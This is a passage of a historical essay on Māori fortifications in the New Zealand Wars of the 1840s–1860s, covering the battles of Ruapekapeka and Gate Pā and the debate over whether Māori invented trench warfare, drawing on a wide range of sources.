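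There is little archaeology to compare with these descriptions. Gunfighter pā are often tapu, or sacred and restricted, because people died there, so archaeologists rarely dig them. The first they excavated was Te Oropuriri, near New Plymouth, where they found a network of trenches, a long pit that was probably a bunker, and a rua, or underground storage pit, containing 20 empty powder flasks. They found hardly any bullets, so there was probably no battle there. People fortified the village in the 1850s during a feud within Puketapu, a local hapū, over whether to sell land. This is too late to show where the design came from, but it shows that Māori dug trenches and pits to defend against one another. The Department of Conservation's *Fortifications of the New Zealand Wars*, a survey of 505 sites, lists 19 pā from that feud and notes that artillery was not a factor in it.

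### Puketutu and the cost of fighting outside

In 1845 the northern leaders had to adapt this inherited design to an enemy with regular infantry, heavy guns and plenty of powder. They fought from three forts in about eight months, and the events just before each one influenced its design.

| Fort | What the builders had just faced | Main features and changes | How the British tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
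| Puketutu, May 1845 | Skirmishes in open country with Nene's followers | Flax padding on the outer fence and stones piled at its foot | Twelve rockets, with no cannon and no assault on the fence |
| Ōhaeawai, June–July 1845 | Heavy losses outside the fort at Puketutu | A gap at the foot of the fence for firing from the trench, and a garrison that fought from inside | Light guns for eight days, one heavy gun and a failed assault |
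| Ruapekapeka, December 1845 – January 1846 | Fire from a 32-pounder and from a hill above the fort | A bigger fort in remote forest, with a heavy stockade, bunkers and a well | Two weeks of shelling that ended in a breach |

Heke's pā, Puketutu, stood on flat land beside Lake Ōmāpere. It measured about 120 yards (110 metres) each way, with projections on its sides and, in places, three lines of palisade. Cowan's *The New Zealand wars* describes a trench about 5 feet deep between the inner and middle lines. The builders tied bundles of green flax over the outer fence, a new technique, and heaped volcanic stones against its foot. The stones would stop a musket ball, but they would also have blocked the gap under the fence through which Māori usually fired, so the defenders had to use loopholes higher up. At Ōhaeawai the builders kept the flax and left the foot of the fence open.

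Lieutenant Colonel Hulme reached Puketutu on 8 May without cannon, although a cart road ran most of the way. He had a rocket tube instead, which fired twelve rockets from about 150 yards and achieved nothing. The eastern side and the rear of the fort were unfinished, and Cowan thought a careful look would probably have shown him how weak they were. Hulme had three storming parties ready, but the battle took place outside the walls.

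Kawiti had arrived with about 300 men and hidden them below a low rise to the east, planning to catch the British from behind. Hōne Ropiha, a Māori guide with the troops, spotted them when they were within 50 yards of the soldiers, who fired a volley and charged with bayonets. Heke ran a red flag up and down inside the pā as a signal, and about 150 of his men came out to join a second attack. The soldiers drove both groups back. Fourteen of the British force died and 44 were wounded. At least 30 Māori were killed, including one of Kawiti's sons. Kawiti was slightly hurt and nearly died when the soldiers ran over him.

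Hulme ran out of food and retreated the next day. Cowan calls the battle a virtual victory for the Māori because they kept their pā, while NZHistory calls it a marginal British victory. The fort held, but the British barely tested it. The small Māori force lost fighters in the ambush that it could not replace, and the ambush showed that Māori could not expect to beat British infantry armed with bayonets in the open. Kawiti did not try another such ambush at Ōhaeawai. His people waited behind the fence for the British to come, and the one party that left to raid the hill went under cover of the forest.

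### The building and siege of Ruapekapeka

Ōhaeawai had shown that a small garrison could defeat an assault, but the fort had two weaknesses. Puketapu, a hill less than a third of a mile away according to *The New Zealand wars*, overlooked the whole fort. Despard had also eventually brought up a heavy gun, and he could do so again with more ammunition. FitzRoy's attempt to negotiate gave Kawiti several months to prepare.

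He chose a broad ridge in dense forest, about 10 kilometres inland from the nearest place where warships could fire. There was no village to protect. The fort covered about 110 by 80 metres, more than twice the area of Ōhaeawai. It had two rows of palisade in some places and three in others, made of pūriri trunks 7 metres long and sunk almost 3 metres into the ground. Flax covered the outside. Trenches ran in front of and behind the palisades, joined by passages so a man could go forward to fire and come back to reload. The outline is still clear from the air. *Ngā Tohuwhenua Mai Te Rangi*, a book of archaeology from aerial photographs, shows a continuous line of rectangular pits just inside the stockade, with a bastion on the south side and flanking positions at the northern corners.

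The name Ruapekapeka means "the bat's nest" and comes from the bunkers. Tawai Kawiti's account compares them to calabashes buried with the narrow end upwards. Each held 15 to 20 people, who entered through a small round hole at the top. The shape made sense against mortars, since a falling shell would have to land almost exactly on the hole to get in.

George Grey, who replaced FitzRoy in November, also tried to negotiate, then sent Despard with nearly 1,200 men. About 450 Māori under Nene and other chiefs went with them. Kawiti and Heke had around 500. Despard was much better armed than at Ōhaeawai, with three naval 32-pounders, an 18-pounder, two howitzers (short guns that fired shells), a 6-pounder, four mortars and two rocket tubes. His force set out in early December, building a road as it went, and took two weeks to move the first heavy guns about 20 kilometres into range. Bentley gives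 four weeks for the hauling, which probably includes the time taken to get every gun into its final position. Kawiti's people had already dragged at least three guns of their own over the same ground.

The bombardment began on 27 December. The British never had enough men to surround the pā, and its defenders came out to skirmish. By 9 January Despard had built one stockade for guns about 400 yards from the pā and a smaller one closer in, and his men had felled the trees in front of them. The main battery was a small earthwork, about 35 by 25 metres, because the gunners feared a counter-attack. Kawiti's artillery did little. An 18-pounder broke his carronade with a direct hit, although *The New Zealand wars* repeats a story that some Europeans caused most of the damage still visible on it when they blew it up for fun many years later.

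On 10 January, with Grey watching, all the guns fired together and opened a breach, which Despard had never had at Ōhaeawai. Early the next morning, a Sunday, Wiremu Waka Turau, the brother of one of the allied chiefs, went up to the fort and found it very quiet. A small party of troops climbed in and met almost no one except Kawiti and a few followers, who were apparently taken by surprise. More troops followed. Then the rest of the garrison, who were outside to the south, attacked from the forest edge and tried to get back in. They withdrew after about four hours of fighting.

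Reports put the British dead at 12 to 14 and the wounded at around 30. Most of them probably fell behind the fort, since the troops met serious resistance only when they tried to go past its southern side. The Māori loss that day is unknown, though Engineering New Zealand's *Ruapekapeka Pa* gives about 30 killed and wounded. Heke and Kawiti later said that about 60 on their side had died in the whole war.

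### Why was the fort nearly empty?

The traditional explanation is that the defenders, many of them devout Christians, were at prayer and expected the British to keep the Sabbath too. The story is an early one, since the missionary Richard Davis wrote in his diary three days afterwards that the defenders had not expected a fight on a Sunday and that most of them were outside the fort. Kawiti's descendants also passed down an account of a church service. But both sides had fought on a Sunday at Ōhaeawai six months earlier, so nobody in Kawiti's camp had good reason to feel safe.

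Others believe the defenders left on purpose. In one version, Heke wanted to draw the British through the empty fort and into the forest, where the garrison had prepared breastworks and the soldiers could not form a line. NZHistory mentions this possibility, and also says the garrison may have been covering the removal of its wounded or may have decided that it had delayed the British for long enough.

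The breastworks are good evidence that the defenders planned to fight behind the fort at some point. But if the fort was a trap, it is hard to explain why Kawiti, a senior chief, would have stayed inside as bait with a handful of men and then let the enemy surprise him. His people also fought for hours to get back in, which is odd if they had meant to give the fort up. They may have been trying to save Kawiti, who they feared was dead.

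*Ngā Tohuwhenua Mai Te Rangi* gives the simplest explanation, which is that steady shelling had forced most of the garrison to camp behind the defences. The bunkers could keep people alive, but nobody could cook, sleep properly or move about above ground while the guns were firing. Water may have been a problem too. Lieutenant Henry Balneavis of the 58th Regiment, who called the fort "a model of engineering" in his journal, also noted that its defenders seemed short of food and water. The well was just outside the south-west part of the perimeter, and Despard had written on 9 January that he expected to destroy the defences at the south-west corner. Their destruction would have made fetching water very dangerous.

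Most of the garrison was probably outside the pā because of the shelling, and some may well have been praying there that Sunday morning. They had prepared a fighting position in the forest, but they don't seem to have expected the British to enter the pā when they did.

Peace followed within weeks. Kawiti was willing to go on fighting, but he and Heke said they would stop if the troops left Ngāpuhi land, and Nene carried messages between them and the governor. Grey faced growing trouble around Wellington and accepted Nene's advice that mercy would keep the north quiet. He ended martial law, pardoned everyone and took no land. The Crown didn't put the flagstaff back up while Kawiti lived. Belich, as quoted by Hilliard, calls the British success a "paper victory", and the terms were indeed generous for a beaten enemy. But Grey got the quiet he wanted, as Māori in the Bay of Islands never again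 took up arms against the Crown.

### A fort that Kawiti could afford to lose

Despard seems to have gained nothing at Ruapekapeka except the fort, though he called its capture a "brilliant success". As Engineering New Zealand points out, the fort guarded no border, commanded no important route and protected no settlement. When Kawiti's people left, they lost no crops, homes or ancestral village. They carried their dead about four miles to Waiomio. By custom, bloodshed had made the fort tapu, so they would probably have left even if they had won.

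The fortifications took a lot of labour to build. If the pūriri trunks averaged 25 centimetres across, each weighed about a third of a tonne. A single close-set row around just half of the 380-metre perimeter would have needed about 760 trunks, or roughly 250 tonnes of timber, which is half a tonne for each person in the garrison. The defenders also had to dig the trenches and bunkers. But they did this work before the siege, at a time that suited them and on ground they knew. The British then had to spend more than a month moving a large force and its guns through a forest, which they could do only because the colony was not fighting on the same scale anywhere else.

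A traditional pā protected what an enemy wanted, so its loss could ruin a community. Ruapekapeka had no strategic value, but it served a purpose by giving the British a reason to attack a place where success would bring them very little. This worked only if they chose to attack. Grey, the new governor, could have left the fort alone, and no town would have fallen because of it. But Kawiti was inside, openly defying his authority, and Grey could not easily ignore that.

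It also depended on the defenders having somewhere else to go and food when they got there. The northern alliance was weaker here. Wright argues that Nene's forces lay across the areas that supplied Heke, and an expendable fort could not change that. It could keep fighters alive and waste the enemy's time, but the fighters' families still needed gardens, which they could not move. Kawiti lost little by giving up Ruapekapeka because the British were not then trying to take the land around it.

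### Did Māori invent trench warfare?

Few people outside New Zealand's universities paid much attention to these forts before Belich wrote about them. *The New Zealand Wars and the Victorian Interpretation of Racial Conflict* (Belich, 1986) described the modern pā as a system of trenches and bunkers that Europe did not match until 1915. In a 1998 television series, Belich went further and said that Māori had invented trench warfare. Newspapers printed many letters of protest, and Pugsley repeatedly attacked the idea in the magazine *New Zealand Defence Quarterly*. Hilliard thought the critics had a point, but also regretted that the public argued about bunkers instead of discussing how much the country's later prosperity owed to the land taken in the wars.

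The argument is confusing because it combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that Māori developed their system independently, that they were the first to do so, and that European armies learned from them.

The claim that Māori developed the design independently is strong. Northern Māori were using trenches, flanking projections and light outer fences in the 1830s, and Māori had been making ditches, banks and storage pits for centuries. Even Belich's critics accept this much, including Pugsley, who traces the forts to the Musket Wars. ColinXY (2026) argues against Belich's claims in the blog post *Did Maori Invent Trench Warfare*, but agrees that Māori communities devised their firing pits, traversed trenches and shelters independently.

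One piece of evidence suggests that an outsider helped design the forts. In 1877 Hugh Carleton published a footnote about the recent death of a man called Tapara, "a native of the East Indies" who had lived among Māori, and said that he had drawn the lines of the famous forts. Fergus Clunie, a conservator, has suggested that Tapara might have picked up the basics of fortification from the East India Company, which ruled much of India and had its own army. This is possible, since foreigners lived with many iwi and Ngāpuhi men had served on whaling ships, so northern Māori had some contact with European ideas. But a footnote written three decades after the forts were built is thin evidence, and Carleton credited Tapara only with their outline. One well-travelled adviser could have improved the angles of a fence without being the source of the trenches, the flax or the bunkers. It is fair to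 say that Māori developed the system "independently" in the sense that they worked it out through their own wars, though outsiders may have contributed to it.

Māori were not the first to use trenches in war, since European armies had dug them in sieges for centuries. At Maastricht in 1673, the French engineer Vauban brought his troops up to the walls through parallel trenches joined by zigzag approaches, and his method became standard. European engineers also used traverses and built shelters that could resist mortar shells. According to a review in the NZ Herald, Wright concludes that the Māori works were brilliantly innovative but not new.

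Māori may still have been early in relying so completely on trenches and underground shelters against modern guns. Vauban's trenches mainly helped attackers reach a fortress, and the defenders usually stood behind high walls or ramparts. At Ōhaeawai and Ruapekapeka the garrison lived underground and fought from trenches, which gave most of the protection a wall would have given. The notes to *Ngā Tohuwhenua Mai Te Rangi* place the Bay of Islands before the Crimean War in their chronology. But Belich's date of 1915 is much too late, because Russian soldiers held Sevastopol from earthworks and shelters in 1854 and 1855. Ten years later, both armies at Petersburg, in the American Civil War, lived for months in trenches with covered dugouts.

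The design of Kawiti's fort had a good deal in common with a section of the Western Front, but its purpose was almost the opposite. The trenches of the First World War ran for hundreds of kilometres, and an army that lost its line lost the country behind it. Kawiti's fort had a perimeter of a few hundred metres and an open back, and he was prepared to abandon it.

The British had the chance to learn from the design. Engineering New Zealand records that military engineers surveyed Ruapekapeka twice, built a scale model for teaching and laid the plans before the House of Commons. Balneavis made a model that went on show at the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, and Collinson's description of the northern forts appeared in the Royal Engineers' papers in 1853. Engineering New Zealand says that the British used this knowledge in the Crimea and that it led to the trenches of the First World War,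 but it gives no order, manual or officer's letter to support this.

Pā are unlikely to have been the model for European trenches. At Sevastopol the British were the besiegers, and they dug towards the city by methods that came down from Vauban. The defences that most resembled a gunfighter pā belonged to the Russians, who had their own engineers and did not need a model in London. Collinson was mainly interested in how to blow pā open, as one would expect from an officer who might have to attack one. Some engineer may have remembered the plans when he designed a shelter. But by 1914 European armies could draw on several large wars of their own, and machine guns and fast-firing artillery forced their men underground. Without a document that connects European trenches to New Zealand, the likeness is better explained by soldiers in different places finding the same protection from gunfire.

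## How the defenders won at Gate Pā

Eighteen years after Ruapekapeka, Pene Taka Tuaia, of the local iwi Ngāi Te Rangi, designed Gate Pā at Tauranga, on the Bay of Plenty coast. O'Malley, in Unsettling's *Pukehinahina (Gate Pā), 29 April 1864* (2025), writes that he had seen Kawiti's forts at Ōhaeawai and Ruapekapeka at close range. Royal Marines History's *Battle of Gate Pā (Pukehinahina)* says only that he "is said to have learnt" his engineering in the Northern War. Either way, his fort closely resembled the earlier ones, since its garrison also sheltered underground and fired from trenches. The main difference was that the fence at Ōhaeawai held the attackers outside, in front of the defenders' guns, while at Gate Pā the attackers got in quite easily and met the worst of the fire inside.

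### Why British troops came to Tauranga

Grey sent troops to Tauranga in January 1864 to stop men and arms from reaching the Waikato, according to Te Ara's *Gate Pā, Tauranga*. They occupied a mission station on a peninsula in the harbour, now the centre of the city. A tribal history, Pae Korokī's *Ngāi Te Rangi and the Battle of Pukehinahina (Gate Pā)*, counts 109 men from three hapū who fought in the Waikato. It rejects the accusation that Tauranga Māori also supplied food and ammunition, and argues that the government wanted a pretext to confiscate land. It points out that the colonial treasurer had sailed for England before the troops landed, to offer confiscated Tauranga land as part of the security for a £3 million loan.

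Simons (2014), in *The Causes of the Battle of Gate Pa*, also believes that the premier, Whitaker, planned the expedition with confiscation in mind. Its first commander, Colonel Carey, had orders to burn crops and seize livestock. The local archdeacon and the civil commissioner urged him not to, and he left the farms alone. Many people at Tauranga did not support the Māori King, and Grey changed the orders to a passive blockade.

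The Ngāi Te Rangi fighters had hurried home to meet an invasion, but the invaders stayed in camp. Rāwiri Puhirake, the rangatira who came closest to leading them all, had several pā ready inland, and his younger men were impatient. He sent challenges to Colonel Greer, who had taken over the camp, and in one he set 1 April as the day of battle. Greer had about 600 men, too few to attack and guard his base at the same time, and his orders ruled out an attack anyway. So Puhirake moved closer, and on 16 April his people began to fortify Pukehinahina, a ridge about five kilometres from the camp, on the boundary between mission land and Māori land. The troops named the fort after a gate on that boundary.

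This finally provoked an attack, but a much bigger one than Puhirake can have wanted. Greer thought the new fort was the first step in an assault on his camp, especially since Puhirake had written that he would have breakfast there. Greer asked for help, and Cameron came himself with another 1,200 men and more artillery, as Simons records in *Overview*. Puhirake had expected to fight part of Greer's garrison, perhaps with a large East Coast war party on his side (about 700 strong, according to Osborne in *Context*). British and colonial troops, their Te Arawa allies and the guns of two ships turned that party back at Maketū, farther along the coast, on 28 April. The Waikato fighting had also ended by then, so the blockade had little left to prevent.

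### Two redoubts behind a flimsy fence

The ridge was a neck of land about 500 yards (460 metres) wide, with swamp on both sides. *General Cameron's Despatch to His Excellency the Governor, Sir George Grey* describes an oblong redoubt, or enclosed earthwork, on the highest point. A palisade and a post-and-rail fence surrounded it, and rifle pits ran from its sides to the swamps. There were two redoubts, though Cameron mentioned only one. Lieutenant Horatio Robley of the 68th Regiment, who sketched the interior the next morning, found a large enclosure and a small one, joined by a maze of trenches and covered passages about ninety paces long. The *Illustrated London News* printed his description that summer, and NZETC's *The Story Of Gate Pa, April 29th, 1864* reproduces the article.

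NZETC's *The Cyclopedia of New Zealand [Auckland Provincial District]* puts the main redoubt at about 70 yards by 30 (64 by 27 metres) and Cameron's force at 1,695 officers and men. The usual figure for the garrison is 235, which Gate Pā School's *Battle of Gate Pā* breaks down as about 200 Ngāi Te Rangi on one side of the fort and about 35 others, mainly Ngāti Koheriki, on the other. Most estimates fall between 230 and 300. An old Māori veteran quoted in Shepherd's *A Maori Account of the Attack on the Gate Pa* remembered about 500, but he was speaking forty years later and the other accounts do not support him.

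The shelters were low, and the ridge looked almost empty from a distance. Inside, the ground was full of pits where people could sit out a bombardment. The trenches zigzagged so that an intruder could not fire along them. Gaps at the foot of the fence, about five paces apart, let the defenders shoot out at ground level, much as at Ōhaeawai.

The fence was poor. Shepherd's veteran remembered sticking flax stalks into the earth the diggers had thrown up. Schmidt (2010), in *… with their usual cunning*, an essay on pā architecture, notes that the builders took posts and rails from a nearby farm. He argues that the weak fence was a deception. British officers expected a strong fort to have a strong wall, and after Ōhaeawai the Royal Engineers had even built a mock rampart in England to practise getting through one. The weak fence hid the trenches and made whatever was behind it look weak too.

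The effect was probably real, but the intention is harder to prove. The builders had less than two weeks and used what they could find, so they may have had no time for anything better. Cameron also seems to have taken the fence seriously, since he called it "a formidable obstacle to an assaulting column", but he wrote that after a defeat, when he had a reason to make the fence sound strong.

### Nine hours of shelling

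Cameron had fifteen guns, including the heaviest that either side used on land in 1863 and 1864. The biggest came ashore from HMS *Esk*. Osborne lists the guns in four batteries, 350 to 800 yards (320 to 730 metres) from the fort.

| Gun | Number | Size | Use on 29 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110-pounder Armstrong | 1 | 50 kg projectile | 100 rounds, mainly at the corner on the defenders' left |
| 40-pounder Armstrong | 2 | 18 kg projectile | The same corner |
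| 6-pounder Armstrong | 2 | 2.7 kg projectile | Fire along the defenders' left from across the swamp |
| 24-pounder howitzer | 2 | Bore sized for an 11 kg ball | Breaking down the front fences and banks |
| 8-inch mortar | 2 | 20 cm bore | Dropping shells into the fort |
| Coehorn mortar | 6 | 11 cm bore | Dropping shells into the fort |

The guns fired for about an hour on the afternoon of 28 April and then, with short breaks, from soon after daybreak until four in the afternoon on the 29th. That makes about nine hours, though some writers give eight.

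Pae Korokī's history puts the total at 30 tons of shot and shell, which is possible but looks high. The 110-pounder's 100 rounds weighed about five tons. If each 40-pounder fired as often, the two would add three and a half tons, leaving more than 21 tons for the twelve smaller guns. At an average of 20 pounds a round, each crew would have had to fire about 200 times, or once every two or three minutes all day. The same history says Gate Pā received about twenty times the weight of shell per square yard that the Somme did in 1916. That comparison holds only if nearly all the fire landed inside the very small fort, and much of it landed outside.

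Nobody counted how many British shells missed the pā. Schmidt, citing two writers of the time, says that the defenders put their flag at the rear of the pā because they knew the gunners would aim at it, and that the British wasted a significant amount of ammunition before they noticed. A later newspaper account held by the National Library of New Zealand also says the gunners eventually corrected a mistake in the range. Better evidence comes from the 68th Regiment, which spent the day behind the pā. Greer, its commander, reported in the New Zealand Gazette's *Military Despatch Continuation* that shell splinters kept falling around his men and that he sometimes had to move them. His nearest sentries were about 700 yards back at first, so some shells must have been bursting well beyond the pā.

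But many shells hit the pā. Cameron thought the shooting was excellent, especially from the howitzers. Hōri Ngātai, who was about twenty-five and inside the pā, remembered the fences and parapets crumbling while the explosions covered everyone in dirt, which the rain turned to mud. Ngātai told this story in Wellington in 1903, and Fitzgerald reprints it. Mair writes in *The Story Of Gate Pa, April 29th, 1864* that he translated each sentence as a parliamentary reporter typed it. By the afternoon the shells had wrecked nearly everything above ground, but most of the garrison was still alive below it.

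### The night march and the assault

The northern forts had open backs, and Puhirake may have counted on the swamps to protect the back of his. Cameron learned that troops could get round at low tide. At 6:45 pm on 28 April, Greer set off with the 68th across three-quarters of a mile of mud, nearly knee-deep and within musket range of the shore. Cameron staged a mock attack on the front of the pā to distract the defenders. Greer found the remains of their outpost fires on the far side and guessed that the pickets had gone back to help at the front. By 3 am he was about 1,000 yards behind the fort, close enough to hear people talking in it. His men now cut the garrison off from its water and blocked any retreat in daylight.

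Around noon on the 29th, gunners took a 6-pounder (Osborne says both 6-pounders) across the swamp on the defenders' left. From the high ground beyond, it could fire along the length of the rifle pits on that side, and the men there had to leave. The 110-pounder stopped firing at about three. At four Cameron judged that he had a breach his troops could get through and ordered the assault.

The storming party had 300 men, half of them sailors and marines under Commander Hay of HMS *Harrier* and half from the 43rd Regiment under Lieutenant Colonel Booth. Another 170 under Major Ryan lay as near the fort as they could get, to keep down the fire from the rifle pits, and 300 more waited in reserve. Dips in the ground covered the stormers for much of the way, and they reached the breach with few losses. They occupied most of the main redoubt, and one soldier reported to Cameron that the pā was taken.

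Then the defenders fired into them from very close range. Some shot from pits and trenches almost under the soldiers' feet, where the British could see little more than the muzzles. Others came up with tomahawks and double-barrelled shotguns. Booth and Hay were mortally wounded, and almost every other officer in the column was soon dead or wounded. Cameron sent the reserve forward. Captain Hamilton of the *Esk* climbed onto the parapet, shouted for his men to follow and was killed there by a bullet to the head. About half of the reserve never got inside the works. The men inside suddenly gave way and ran out through the breach, colliding with those still trying to come in. Osborne estimates that the British lost more than 100 men in ten minutes.

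Cameron put off another assault until morning and had a trench dug within a hundred yards of the pā. But the night was wet and very dark, and Greer did not have enough men to close the rear. The defenders crept out in small parties. They did not answer the sentries' volleys, though an occasional shot from the fort suggested that it was still occupied. In the morning the British walked into an empty pā, as they had in 1845.

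### Counting the casualties

The usual figures for British casualties are 31 killed and 80 wounded. The official return, printed with Greer's *Military Despatch & Casualties*, lists 28 killed and 83 wounded, but notes that three of the wounded officers and four of the wounded men had since died. Counting the three officers as killed gives the usual figures, which therefore probably leave out the four men. If so, at least 35 died. Osborne counts 33 dead and 73 wounded.

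Ten of the dead were officers. Simons writes in *Timeline* that only one of those who dined with the archdeacon the night before the battle survived it. Twenty of the 111 casualties were from the 68th, which was behind the fort, so about 90 came from the fighting at the breach.

Māori losses are less certain. Ngātai remembered about 25 killed. O'Malley gives 19 to 32 killed and about 25 wounded, and Osborne gives 29 killed and 35 wounded. The British found about 20 bodies and six wounded people in and around the works, according to Cameron's despatch as printed in the New Zealand Gazette. Cameron assumed that the true loss was "very heavy" and that the garrison had carried many away, but defeated commanders often assume this. Pae Korokī's history lists 14 Ngāi Te Rangi dead by name, and 11 wounded, two of whom died in May. According to the same history, half of the iwi's dead fell in the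 swamp, either escaping or fetching water. Greer's men saw 16 people fall when a group broke out past them. If even half of those died, the bombardment and the assault together killed perhaps twenty people inside the fort.

### Why did the storming party collapse?

Some people at the time blamed the British retreat on cowardice, and others blamed a grudge between the soldiers and their officers. Cameron wrote that he was "at a loss" to explain it, except by the pā's confusing interior and the loss of so many leaders. Historians have mostly argued about whether the defenders had planned to cause it.

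Belich thinks the garrison deliberately hid until the stormers were inside and then opened fire. In their 2018 book *Victory at Gate Pā?*, Buddy Mikaere and Simons reject this and argue that the battle just happened to unfold that way. O'Malley, whose article was originally a review of the book, replies that Ngātai remembered an order from Puhirake to hold fire until he gave the signal. Pae Korokī's history includes the same order and describes a plan from the start to let the troops in and trap them. The British accounts also fit Belich's view. The *Illustrated London News* reported that nobody in the pā had shown themselves all day, that a rumour spread through the camp that the defenders were escaping, and that the stormers came under fire from people hidden beneath them. Robley drew one of the holes they hid in.

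However, the defenders began firing before the British were inside. Ngātai described shooting at the stormers as soon as they were well within range, before they reached the breach. The *Illustrated London News* likewise reported that the garrison answered the covering party's fire almost at once. Puhirake's order may therefore have applied mainly to the bombardment, when firing back would have wasted powder and shown the gunners where to aim. A garrison that obeyed it would have looked dead or gone at four o'clock, whether or not anyone intended to let 300 men into the fort.

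The rival explanation appeared in the *New Zealand Herald* in September 1864 (Papers Past, *The Gate Pah*). The *Herald* claimed that most of the garrison had slipped out the back under cover of the smoke, but that the 68th drove them in again. It said the stormers thought the few people still in the trenches were the whole garrison, so they mistook the returning men for a relief force and panicked. Ngātai supports part of this. He said that the men who leapt from the rifle pits fought alongside others whom the 68th had forced back, and he had no obvious reason to invent a failed escape by his own side.

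The timing is a serious problem for the *Herald*'s claim that the garrison had left and returned. Greer, writing two days after the battle, put the main rush from the rear of the pā at about five o'clock, when the assault had been over for most of an hour. Cameron enclosed Greer's report with his own but still could not explain the repulse. A returning garrison would have been a much better excuse than confusion, yet he did not use it. He also described fierce fighting as soon as his men got in, which could not have happened if the fort was nearly empty. The *Herald* was defending Cameron against a London military paper at the time, and its version conveniently cleared both him and his troops.

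Ngātai could still have been right. Greer moved his men up close behind the pā when a rocket signalled the assault, and one of his officers stopped several attempts to get out on the other flank, though Greer does not say when. A few defenders could easily have tried to leave around four, met the 68th and come back in time for the fight. Their return would have added to the shock, but the *Herald*'s story requires the fort to have emptied first, and a few defenders leaving would not have emptied it.

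Ngātai also thought the troops suffered most from crossfire between the two redoubts, particularly from the smaller one, according to NZETC's fuller text of his story. Neither theory gives this enough attention. Men who had just taken the larger redoubt were standing in the open, in front of a second position that Cameron's description of the fort does not mention. They were also badly crowded. The main redoubt covered about 2,100 square yards, so 300 men had seven square yards each, and trenches took up much of that. They had hardly any cover except holes that already had defenders in them, and soon almost no one was left to give orders.

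Concealment seems to have mattered most, whether or not Puhirake meant it as a trap. It made the bombardment less deadly because the gunners could see little to fire at except the fence. Cameron also could not tell what nine hours of shelling had done, since a silent fort with a hole in its wall looks the same whether the people in it are dead, gone or waiting. To find out, he had to send men in, and once they were inside, his artillery could not help them and his men's rifles had no advantage over a shotgun. But concealment protected the garrison only against an enemy in a hurry to send men in. Cameron could have kept the guns firing for another day, with the 68th between the defenders and their water.

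### The code of conduct and the wounded

At the end of March, a month before the battle, Greer received a letter setting out how Ngāi Te Rangi would fight. Hēnare Taratoa, a lay reader in the Anglican Church, wrote it on behalf of Puhirake and other chiefs. Simons's *The Rules at the Battles of Gate Pa and Te Ranga, 1864* prints its four rules. The defenders would spare any wounded or captured soldier who turned the butt of his musket or the hilt of his sword towards them. If they caught a soldier travelling unarmed, they would hand him over to the law. A soldier who fled to a priest's house would be safe there, even if he was carrying his gun. They would not harm unarmed settlers, women or children. British officers were puzzled by the letter and did not reply.

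Simons sees the influence of Christianity in the letter, and perhaps of the Reverend J. A. Wilson, a missionary who had urged similar rules on Māori in Taranaki in 1861, after fighters there killed captured soldiers. Puhirake reportedly proposed laws for war at Tauranga in 1862. The first Geneva Convention, on the care of wounded soldiers, came a few months after Gate Pā, so the chiefs cannot have copied it.

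The defenders kept their word. Booth and several other wounded men lay in the pā all night, and the British found them alive in the morning. Cameron noted that nobody had mistreated them or mutilated the dead. The defenders took weapons, as Puhirake had said they could. Some also gave the wounded water, even though Greer had cut off the defenders' own supply and anyone who went for more risked being shot.

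People still disagree about who did this. The monument to Puhirake at Tauranga and a window in Lichfield Cathedral both credit Taratoa, but the case for him is circumstantial. He had written the rules, and when he died in June at Te Ranga, the next battle, he was carrying a paper headed with the biblical verse about feeding a hungry enemy and giving him drink. That shows what he believed, but it doesn't establish that he was the one who acted on the night of 29 April.

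The evidence for Hēni Te Kiri Karamū, the only woman in the pā during the fighting, is more direct. Before he died, Booth is supposed to have told an army doctor that a Māori woman who spoke English had given him water. Pae Korokī's *A Brief Summary* records that Hēni said the same about thirty years later. Booth's words are second-hand and her account is late, but they agree on an unusual detail, and O'Malley sees no reason to doubt her. She very probably gave Booth the water, but several men lay wounded in the trenches, and Taratoa or others may well have helped them too.

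## How British commanders learned to avoid frontal assault

The assault on Gate Pā was not typical of British tactics in the 1860s. By the time Cameron's stormers retreated through the breach there, he and other commanders had already found several ways to take a pā, or make it useless, without charging its front. The methods countered different strengths of the fort, and all had drawbacks.

| Method | Where | What it dealt with | Cost | Limit |
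|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digging a trench up to the fort | Taranaki, 1860–61; Ōrākau, 1864 | Close-range fire from covered pits | Days or weeks of labour under fire | A garrison with an open back could leave |
| Landing troops behind the fort from a river | Meremere, 1863 | A strong front across the way south | Armoured steamers and barges | It needed deep water and a landing place |
| Attacking front and rear together | Rangiriri, 1863 | The defenders' line of retreat | Heavy losses when the rear force came late | Troops in front still had to storm earthworks |
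| Marching past the fort to its food supply | Pāterangi, 1864 | A line too strong to storm | The killing of villagers | It needed guides, and something the defenders could not abandon |
| Attacking before the builders finished | Te Ranga, 1864 | Deep trenches and covered shelters | A charge across open ground | Troops had to find the builders in time |

### Puketakauere

In June 1860, three months into the First Taranaki War, Te Ātiawa and fighters from Ngāti Maniapoto refortified two old pā, Puketakauere and Onukukaitara, which stood some 200 yards apart on a hill about 1.8 kilometres from a British camp at Waitara. NZHistory's *Puketakauere (1860)* explains that Onukukaitara had an ordinary palisade, but its real defences were the rifle pits and underground shelters around it. The article puts no more than 200 men in the pā and another 150 in the pits and gullies outside, and quotes a British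 officer who thought the place "looked innocent enough as seen from the camp".

The best description of the pits is in *The War in New Zealand*, a lecture given in London in 1862 by Captain Pasley of the Royal Engineers, who had served in the campaign. He gives their usual size as 4 feet deep, 4 feet wide and 8 to 10 feet long, set 3 feet behind the fence. The diggers roofed about three-quarters of each pit with split timber under 3 or 4 feet of earth and fern, leaving a slit of 12 to 15 inches to fire through. Only heavy mortars could do much harm to the people inside, and the British had none there.

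Major Thomas Nelson attacked on 27 June with about 350 men. According to *Incidents of The Maori War*, he had served with credit in the East and was looking for a chance to teach the enemy a lesson. He sent one party against the front with two howitzers and two others round the sides to cut off the retreat. The howitzers fired 46 shells from about 400 yards without making a breach. The frontal party attacked anyway and came under fire from pits it had not noticed, while the men sent to the rear got stuck in a swamp. Thirty of the British force died and 34 were wounded, together nearly one in five. British reports claimed 130 to 150 Māori dead, but the true number was between five and eight.

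Nelson blamed Colonel Gold, who was bringing reinforcements from New Plymouth and could not cross a flooded river. But Nelson had never signalled that the attack had begun. His plan was meant to stop the defenders from escaping through the open back of the fort, as the garrisons of the northern forts had always done, but he had too few men for it. He split 350 soldiers into three parties against about the same number of defenders, so each party was outnumbered and, as Pasley noted, too far from the others to help them.

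### Pratt's saps

Major General Thomas Pratt took over from Gold in August. He thought that losing a pā meant little to Māori, who could build another, but that one more British repulse might bring every wavering iwi into the war. If he was right, the British had much more to lose than Māori in each frontal assault. Pratt wanted to show that he could take the strongest pā slowly and with few losses.

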